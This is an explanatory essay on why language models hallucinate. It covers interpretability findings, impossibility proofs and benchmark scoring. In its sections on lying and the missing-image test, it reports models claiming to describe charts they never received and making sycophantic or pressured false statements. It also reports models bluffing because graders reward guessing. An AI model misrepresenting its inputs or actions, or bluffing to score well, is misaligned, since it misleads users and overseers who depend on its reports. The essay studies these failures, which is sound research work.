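Models appear to represent whether a name is familiar, and this affects whether they answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few directions from a large set. One direction was active almost only on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

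To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered the assistant version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost every time, and even made it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average. In one case, though, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after the direction was added. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

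Some of the network's later components retrieve facts by attending to the name, and the "unknown" direction works partly by reducing that attention. The researchers had found both directions using the base model, so post-training probably taught the assistant to decline based on a signal the base model already had.

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described a related mechanism in Claude. Its tendency to decline questions is active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. Claude normally declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude claimed that he played chess.

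If a familiar name is enough to suppress the default, the model will answer even when it lacks the particular fact. This could explain the invented birthdays for Adam Kalai. His papers make his name familiar, but few texts give the date. It would also fit the finding by Fan and colleagues that models decline more often when asked about invented works than about obscure real ones. Neither test examined the models' activations, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

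On this account, the model has a correct signal that the name is familiar, but no signal that "03-07" is false. It errs by treating familiarity as a sign that it can answer. The model's reports about itself don't reliably reflect this internal signal either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes".

### When is a false answer a lie?

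A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but presents as true. To lie in this sense, a model must represent the claim as false, whereas "bullshit" requires only indifference to the truth. A model can hallucinate without representing the claim as false.

MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests for lying without examining activations. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, and separate neutral prompts about the same fact establish what the model believes. MASK counts the statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. It measures accuracy separately, by checking whether the belief is true.

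Suppose a publisher has printed 1869 instead of 1859 as the publication date of *On the Origin of Species* and asks a model to defend it. If the model tells the publisher 1869 and gives the same date in a neutral conversation, it is wrong but honest. If it gives 1859 in the neutral conversation but tells the publisher 1869, its answers fit the pattern of a lie.

Some contradictions in a test like MASK could be failed retrieval rather than lies. In the experiments on known facts, models also answered correctly under a neutral prompt and incorrectly under another, even though the second prompt asked for the truth. One could estimate how many contradictions are retrieval failures by adding a third prompt that is as long and elaborate as the pressure prompt but gives no reason to lie. The direction of the errors would also help distinguish the two, because retrieval failures should not consistently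 favour whoever is applying the pressure.

Current probes for truth are too unreliable to serve as an independent check. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four. But they did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on cases where the user expected a false statement.

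### Describing an image that never arrived

Some false statements are about what the model itself has received or done. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from questions about charts. It classified 87 per cent of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9 per cent from GPT-5's reasoning version. In a test with broken web browsing tools, the rates were 61 per cent for o3 and 11 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete such tasks.

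Suppose a model receives no chart but replies that the blue line in the chart peaks at 0.8. That number might be right by luck, but the reply falsely implies that the model read it from the chart, so the reply is a hallucination in the working sense. It is a lie only if the model also represented the chart as missing. The chart's absence from the input doesn't establish that, because a model can fail to register that something is absent.

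Reasoning models provide some further evidence because they write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. If a model writes in its reasoning that no image arrived and then describes a blue line in its reply, it has contradicted itself, and it is reasonable to call this a lie. If it describes the blue line as though it were there in both its reasoning and its reply, the error looks like an ordinary hallucination. The 87 per cent figure doesn't separate these cases, and OpenAI itself writes that earlier models would "hallucinate answers" when an image was missing.

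OpenAI also used a program to monitor the reasoning in a large sample of ordinary conversations. It flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive. This is closer to a test for lying, but the flags cover various behaviours, some of them minor. About a fifth of the flags on a test set were false alarms, and that share could be higher in ordinary use if deception is rarer there.

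The missing-image test became harder to interpret with the next models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, and reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning version was more willing to invent one than earlier models. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict demands such as "Only output an integer". A model that replies "7" misleads the user about having seen the chart, but the required format left it no way to say that the chart was missing.

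## How does hallucination differ from a failure of reasoning or understanding?

Readers can't tell from a wrong number alone, such as "7" in reply to a question about a missing chart, how the model arrived at it. The model may have started from a false premise, reasoned incorrectly from true facts, or misunderstood an idea in the question. Some people call only the first a hallucination, and call the second a failure of reasoning and the third a failure of understanding.

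### One question, three ways to fail

Suppose someone asks how much of a 16-gram sample of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, is left after 24 days. Its half-life, the time in which half of it decays, is about 8 days, so the sample halves three times, from 16 grams to 8, then 4, then 2. A model could get this wrong in any of the three ways.

| Failure | What the model writes | Its answer | Test |
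|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | The half-life is 12 days, so the sample halves twice | 4 grams | Supply the missing fact |
| Bad inference | The half-life is 8 days and 24 ÷ 8 = 4, so the sample halves four times | 1 gram | Supply all the premises |
| Misapplied concept | Half is gone after 8 days and the other half after 16 | Nothing | Vary the wording and ask about new cases |

If the model's only error was the false half-life, it should answer "2 grams" once someone tells it the half-life is 8 days. The model that divided badly already had the right half-life, so it may well fail again even when given every premise.

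A model that misunderstands half-life can fail that test too. It might recite the definition correctly and still conclude that a drug with a half-life of six hours is gone after twelve. To tell this misunderstanding from an arithmetic slip, one also has to try new cases. A slip tends to come and go as the numbers change, but a model with this misunderstanding should conclude every time that no drug is left after two half-lives.

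The tests give evidence about an error but don't prove what caused it. Supplying the right half-life can fix the answer even when the model had stored that fact but failed to retrieve it. Two errors can also cancel out. A model that wrongly gives the half-life as 6 days and then miscalculates 24 divided by 6 as 3 will still reach the correct answer, "2 grams".

All three wrong answers in the table are hallucinations in the working sense, because each states a false amount as fact. None would be if the model had marked them as guesses. The working sense depends on what the reader is told, so it covers all three answers even though the three-way distinction separates them by where the error began.

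### Sorting errors by belief or by output

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. They exclude planning errors, in which the model's picture is basically correct but it chooses a poor action, and incentive errors, in which the model may represent its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway.

In the web-page example, the agent that tries to click a nonexistent "Submit" button has a false belief about the page. If it identified the real buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but clicked "Cancel" to pay, that would be a planning error. An incentive error might follow if the agent can't tell whether the payment went through but reports that it did.

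Liu and colleagues vary this example to argue that better calibration isn't enough. Suppose the page does have a "Submit" button, but the agent's picture of the page leaves it out. A well-calibrated agent could avoid making a false claim by replying that it isn't sure how to complete the payment, but the payment would still not go through.

This separation is hard to reconcile with their formal definition, under which any output with a false claim is a hallucination. If a model has low confidence in a birthday but states it anyway, and the date is false, that is an incentive error, but the output still meets the definition. So does an output containing "24 ÷ 8 = 4". Liu and colleagues write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Their categories depend on the model's internal state, which is not part of their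 definition and which an evaluator usually can't see.

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues put false letter counts, such as "There are 3 L's in SPELL", in the same set of errors as misspellings and false birthdays. They don't sort errors by belief. Letter counts follow a simple rule, unlike birthdays, but language models are poorly suited to applying it.

### Why letter counting is a hard case

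In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues report asking how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in all ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues class these answers as intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the prompt. Fan and colleagues might well not count them as hallucinations, since their definition excludes reasoning errors.

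When a model miscounts the Ds in DEEPSEEK, the cause may be a mistake in counting or a false belief about how a token is spelled, since both can produce the same wrong count. The error looks like a failure of reasoning because the question contains everything a person needs to answer it. But the model receives four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of individual letters. To count correctly, it must have learned from other text that the last three contain no D.

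The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. It wrote the word out as D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, in effect supplying the missing premises itself, then checked each letter and arrived at 1. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so V3 had probably learned the spelling too and failed to use it.

The comparison is a little unfair to V3. The prompt asked for the number "with no commentary", so V3 had no room to spell out the word, while R1 could do so in its reasoning before it replied. One could test V3 again without that restriction. If it then spelled the word out and counted correctly, the original failure would have come from answering without spelling the word out first.

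Kalai and colleagues also consider whether models get such questions wrong because the questions are unlike most of the training text. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which some models may get wrong. They think the mismatch between tokens and letters matters more, because reasoning models count letters correctly. That isn't conclusive, since working step by step could also help with an unfamiliar question.

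### When a design hides the difference

Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscount to what they call a poor model. Another example of a poor model is the trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It is therefore wrong half the time, on average, when it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind".

Their bound for poor models gives the same rate because opt, the error rate of the best classifier built from the design, is ½ here. The classifier has to judge four texts: "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same opening with "He", each ending in "her mind" or "his mind". The trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after both openings, so at any threshold the classifier must accept both of those texts or reject both, and it is wrong about exactly one. The same is true of "his mind", so the classifier is wrong about two of the four texts.

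The model can't use the word that decides the answer, "She" or "He", even though it is in the prompt. Repeating at the start of the prompt that the sentence is about a woman would not help. Someone who applied the iodine tests would conclude that the model reasons badly or doesn't understand pronouns, when in fact the information never reaches the prediction.

Tokens don't hide letters completely, since R1 could recover them. Kalai and colleagues don't calculate opt for a modern network, so their bound explains how this kind of error can arise but doesn't predict how often a chatbot will miscount.

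The example also shows how broad their category is. The trigram result is a "generation error rate" in the preprint and a "hallucination rate" in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper. But "He lost it and was completely out of her mind" is a grammatical mistake, and few readers would call it a false claim about the world.

### Better reasoning, more false claims

A model can reason better than its predecessor and still hallucinate more, so false claims are not just a symptom of bad reasoning. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and reported in its launch announcement that the model scored 91.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, against 74.3 per cent for its predecessor o1. But OpenAI (2025) also reported, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, that o3 hallucinated at twice o1's rate on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public facts.

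| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes both published rates are shares of all questions and that the models declined the rest. On that assumption, o1 declined 37 per cent of the PersonQA questions and o3 declined 8 per cent. The share of questions answered was therefore 29 percentage points higher for o3, made up of 12 points more correct answers and 17 points more false ones. Of the questions each model attempted, o1 got about 25 per cent wrong and o3 about 36 per cent.

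OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and that more research was needed to explain why. The figures suggest that o3 had more correct information than o1 and was much less likely to decline to answer. They don't show that longer reasoning gave it false information about people.

How often a model declines to answer can change a great deal while its knowledge and reasoning stay the same. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in its usual form, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8 per cent of the questions and o4-mini on 76.8 per cent. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7 per cent, close to o4-mini's 79.3 per cent, while its accuracy rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent. Most of the original gap in error rates therefore came from how often the two models guessed.

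Other comparisons suggest that general ability and factual reliability are partly separate. Jackson and colleagues compared models' results on AA-Omniscience with their scores on an index of ten tests covering reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but gave many false answers on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored better on AA-Omniscience than several models that were more capable overall.

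Newer models are still uneven in this way. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Sol a hallucination rate of 92 per cent on AA-Omniscience, which means that when it didn't know an answer, it nearly always gave a false one.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved more of the same mathematics problems (97.6 per cent), and its hallucination rate fell to 51 per cent. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose by only 4 percentage points, so the hallucination rate probably fell mostly because the model declined more often when it lacked the answer. Better reasoning can therefore come with fewer false claims, as it did for Astra, or with more, as for o3.

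OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The improvement was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so longer reasoning is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

The launch announcement also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2 per cent and Sol 12.2 per cent. This seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities, because the accompanying text reports a threefold improvement on such claims. The 4.2 per cent should therefore not be read as Astra's rate of error about the world.

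### Research physics and factual recall

Astra's reasoning looks even better in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems with numerical answers that are hard to guess. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. Astra solved 49 of the problems when it could search the web and run its own programs. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

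Astra's 98 per cent in physics and its 51 per cent hallucination rate can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 51 per cent covers only the questions Astra didn't answer correctly. If it got 60 per cent of AA-Omniscience right, for example, it would be wrong on about 20 per cent of all the questions. That would still be ten times its 2 per cent failure rate in physics.

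The conditions also differed. AA-Omniscience allows no tools and asks for facts its designers chose for their difficulty. The physics agents could check their work by running programs, and had up to eight hours for most problems. Being able to check answers may explain some of the difference between Astra's two results. A model can often check a calculation, but it can't work out someone's date of birth from other things it knows.

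The physics problems also require a good deal of factual recall, since many depend on formulas from particular research papers. Losing web search made little difference to most agents. Astra still solved 46 problems without it, and two of its extra failures came from wrongly rejecting a problem as impossible. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. So the same model can recall specialised formulas very well and still invent answers to other factual questions.

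The mistakes of the weaker agents are hard to sort into the three categories. One problem concerned black strings, extended relatives of black holes, in a four-dimensional spacetime. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found a relevant paper and used its formulas, which hold in five dimensions, without adapting them. One could call this a misapplied concept or, equally, correct reasoning from the false premise that the formulas hold in four dimensions.

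Without web search, the same two agents and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made another mistake on this problem by calculating lengths instead of areas, which looks more like a failure of understanding. In a different problem, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a wrong conclusion about how quickly an infinite series converges, both with and without search. That is closer to a bad inference, though these errors all look the same in the final score.

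### Facts that a model can use in only one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Kalai and colleagues include the reversal curse in a list of causes that others have proposed for hallucination.

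Some of this gap could come from the training text, which contains many more pages about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule that out, Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*." The models then could not correctly answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, although they had just learned the same fact in the other order.

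This looks like a failure of reasoning because a person who knows one version can infer the other immediately, although the models could also do so when the original statement was in the prompt. They could not do so when they had only learned the fact in training. The first of the iodine tests would wrongly suggest that the models had never learned the fact, because supplying it fixes the answer.

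GPT-4 is an old model, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. A reasoning model could also work around the problem by listing likely sons and recalling the mother of each. Reasoning would then correct what looks to the user like a gap in knowledge.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use "Potemkin understanding" for cases in which a model explains a concept correctly but can't apply it in ways that anyone who understood it could. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but even after a correct definition, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

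In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't fit. Its explanation would pass a test of factual knowledge. But if it had presented the finished poem as an example of ABAB, that false claim would have been a hallucination under the working definition.

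It is less clear whether GPT-4o misunderstood rhyme. Tokens don't directly represent how a word sounds, so the failure may be more like an error in counting letters than a misunderstanding of rhyme schemes. It could also be a slip, since the model recognised the mistake afterwards. The results for game theory and psychology are better evidence of a wider problem, because applying those concepts doesn't depend on how words sound.

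### How one kind of error becomes another

In a long calculation, the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked physics problems, and the error spread to the later ones. Those answers would have been wrong even if every later step had been valid. The same error would look like a bad inference to someone who read the work from the start and like a false premise to someone who began halfway through.

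Web search can also introduce a false premise. Claude Opus 5.5 found a paper relevant to one of the problems and used the paper's starting values instead of the ones in the prompt. It did not make this mistake without web search. The values were correct for the problem in the paper, so checking the source would not have revealed the error.

Longer chains of reasoning also use more facts, any of which can be wrong. The model may detect a false formula if it leads to an absurd result, but if the result is plausible, the error can remain in the final answer.

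### Causes, remedies or symptoms?

Hallucinations and reasoning failures look the same to the user, who sees a false answer stated as fact, but telling them apart helps in choosing a remedy. Reasoning can't produce a birthday that the model never learned, but a web search may. Search may not help when the model miscounts letters, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but spelling out the word does. Liu and colleagues argue that documents can supply facts but often can't supply an inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

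Even these remedies overlap. A model needs some knowledge to search well, and Jackson and colleagues give understanding acronyms as an example. A model that assumed PGGB was a financial term might look in the wrong places, and a model that found the right paper might still misread it.

The three categories are a poor guide to causes. An invented birthday and an invented book title both look like false premises. The birthday may be missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues suspect that invented references come from how a network stores titles, which would group them with miscounted letters. The reversal curse also looks like ignorance, although the model has learned the fact. To find the cause of a particular error, one has to change the prompt, the tools or the training text and see whether the error disappears.

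Whatever caused the error, the model also failed to say that it was unsure. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues discuss questions whose answers are too hard to compute, such as a request to decrypt a message. With a secure public-key system, the encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, but no feasible calculation recovers it. A model that invents a message could not have found the right one by looking up a fact or reasoning more carefully, but it could have avoided the hallucination by replying "I don't know".

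The same reply would have prevented all three false answers about iodine-131, but the user would still not know how much was left. To work that out, the model would need the right half-life, correct arithmetic and an understanding of what a half-life is.

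## Can later training remove it?

An assistant that replied "I don't know" whenever it lacked an answer would not hallucinate, so teaching that reply in post-training could apparently eliminate hallucination. Several well-known proofs seem to rule this out, but they define hallucination in different ways, and under one definition even "I don't know" is a failure.

### A truth built to defeat every model

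Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns one answer to each question. A function f gives the single correct answer to every question, and the model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from f's. They prove that for any model there is some f that it fails to match. Their proof relies on the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

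The argument defines the correct answers using the models' own answers. Suppose there are three models and three questions, and every answer is a number. We define the correct answer to question 1 as model 1's answer plus 1, and do the same for question 2 with model 2's answer and question 3 with model 3's.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
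| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each model is now wrong about at least one question, although model 3 is right about question 1. The same procedure works for an endless list of models and questions. The list can include every model at every stage of its training, so more training doesn't remove all of a model's errors. In a second version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

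This proves that no model is right under every possible truth, but not that a model must be wrong about people's actual birthdays, which weren't chosen to contradict its answers. Xu and colleagues do name some real tasks that models can't complete, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 8 such strings when n is 3 but more than a trillion when n is 40, so the list soon takes longer to produce than any current model can run. A model could still decline the request, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also concede that their theorem does not apply when a model gets extra information from a database or search engine.

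Errors on infinitely many questions may also matter very little. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of correct answers that every possible model gets wrong on infinitely many questions. They then prove that the probability of a hallucination can still be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be.

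The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can make up a tiny fraction of what users ask. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, but fewer than one user in a million will ask one of them.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that we should blame practical failures on the data or the algorithm, not on the diagonal argument. That seems right, but their theorem is only limited reassurance. It assumes nothing about patterns in the truth, so it could require far more data than anyone can collect.

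### What a model gives up by never being wrong

A second group of proofs is about variety. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game between a program and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid texts, from a list the program can consult. It then reveals the language's members one at a time. After each one, the program has to produce a valid text that has not yet come up, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded.

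Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that a program generally can't work out which set the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still learn to produce valid texts. For any list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, their program eventually stops making errors, but if the list is infinite, there is no fixed limit on how long this takes.

An example adapted from their paper, with whole numbers in place of texts, shows the drawback. One candidate set contains all whole numbers, positive and negative. Each of the others contains some starting number and every whole number above it. So far the adversary has revealed every number from −3 to 10. The program can safely answer 11, then 12, because these belong to every candidate that fits the examples. But −4 is risky, since the true set may start at −3.

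A program that never outputs a number below the lowest it has seen will never be wrong, but if the true set contains all whole numbers, it will always leave out some valid answers. Suppose the program instead includes −4, then drops it when −4 doesn't appear. The adversary can then reveal −4 and do the same with −5, −6 and so on. In that case the true set contains all whole numbers, and the program has repeatedly left out valid ones.

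Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict is general. They say a program has breadth if its possible outputs eventually include every valid text it has not seen. If Gold and Angluin's task is impossible for a list, no program in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both have breadth and avoid invalid texts.

This standard is demanding because a model fails if it can produce even one false text, however improbable, or if there is even one true text it cannot produce. Few users need an assistant that could produce every true statement. Kalavasis and colleagues also use "hallucination" in a narrower sense than the working one, excluding miscalculations and falsehoods copied from the training data.

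When breadth is measured more loosely, avoiding errors requires giving up less of it. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the true set in the long run, for any countable list of candidate sets. Half is the best possible guarantee because the program isn't allowed to repeat what the adversary has revealed, and the adversary may reveal the other half first.

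Allowing errors doesn't always help either. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies programs that may keep making errors indefinitely at a limited rate. For some uncountable collections, this makes an otherwise impossible task possible. For another, no program can guarantee more than a vanishing share of the true set, however often it is allowed to be wrong.

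The most relevant result for post-training comes from Kalavasis and colleagues, who show that a program can have both breadth and validity, for any list one can number, if it also sees texts labelled as invalid. In the whole-number example, labelling −4 as invalid would reveal that the set starts at −3. Pretraining text has no such labels, but human raters and automatic checkers supply them later. In practice they can label only a tiny share of all possible falsehoods, so the theorem shows why this feedback is valuable but doesn't guarantee that any realistic amount is enough.

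### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues dispute claims that hallucination is inevitable. Their preprint describes a system that uses a calculator and a fixed table of answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Whether this system refutes the proofs of inevitability depends on how failure is defined in each proof.

| Definition | What counts as a failure | How the table and calculator do |
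|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Any answer except the single right one, on any possible question | They fail, unless "I don't know" is exempt |
| Suzuki and colleagues | An unacceptable answer, weighted by how often the question comes up | They never fail if "I don't know" is acceptable |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | A possible invalid text, or a valid one that the system can't produce | They produce nothing invalid but have almost no breadth |
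| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood | They never fail |

The system is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must state falsehoods, but it doesn't contradict the theorems. It would also make a very poor chatbot. A practical assistant has to answer many questions while declining the ones it can't answer, and declining those may not require a large model. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that can't process Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability in Māori has to estimate which questions it can answer.

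### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants still guess instead of abstaining after post-training because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability q of being right therefore has an expected score of q, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above 0. A model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it has never seen will gain about ten points for right answers and lose none for the roughly 3,640 false ones.

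Now suppose that each error costs L points. A guess then has an expected score of q − L(1 − q), so, as with the penalty scores described earlier, the model should answer only if

q > L/(1 + L)

The table shows this for three penalties, along with the expected scores of answers that are 60 and 80 per cent likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Answer only if more than this likely to be right | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
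|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving credit for declining to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Exams for people have used both methods. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers and stated this in their instructions.

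### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed how ten influential tests grade answers. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

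The exception is WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, abstaining may score lower than bluffing. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Several of the tests also use a model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

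The review covers a small sample of ten tests, chosen for their influence. HELM as a whole has hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Newer tests such as AA-Omniscience subtract points for errors from the main score. But developers mostly advertise scores on the kinds of test in the review, and the complaint is about those scores. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main tests are scored because they expect that another specialised test for hallucination would have little influence beside them.

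### Two models with the same knowledge and different habits

The less reliable model can score higher on accuracy, as happened with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The two differed mainly in how often they guessed. The first three rows below are from the run by Kalai and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those three.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
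| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. OpenAI's earlier figures, from the GPT-5 system card, show the same pattern. There, o4-mini got 24 per cent of answers right and 75 per cent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong.

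When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 per cent of the questions correctly and the other model 20.2 per cent. But neither did well when errors were penalized. With a penalty of 1 per error, both scored below 0, the score a program would get by declining every question.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself so that the model doesn't have to infer how careful to be. The same model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when unsure if the penalty is high. An evaluator can check whether it adjusts by asking the same questions with several different penalties.

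They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If the answers agree, the user gets the first one. Otherwise, the model abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same score with the check |
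|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With the penalty stated, it helps all four.

Most of that reversal comes from the penalty, whether or not the prompt states it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary questions without mentioning it, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also changes how the models behave. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under the hidden penalty and 0.22 under the stated one, so it evidently withheld some answers that it would otherwise have given.

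However, the models didn't abstain often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. When the stated penalty was zero, the instructions forbade abstaining, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised all four models' scores slightly.

By our calculation from the published scores, about 71 per cent of Gemini's ordinary answers were right and 28 per cent wrong without the check, compared with 61 per cent right and 9 per cent wrong with it. The check therefore removed about 19 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also ten right ones. That is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, where a right answer earns one point. The remaining wrong answers include cases in which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which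 comparing its own answers cannot catch.

### When fine-tuning adds errors

Post-training can also damage what a model has learned. Many people suspected that training on answers containing unfamiliar facts would teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model factual questions with ten different sets of worked examples, using both greedy decoding and random sampling, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-and-answer sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

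The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in the training they did little harm, but as the model learned them, it did worse on other questions. A straight-line formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

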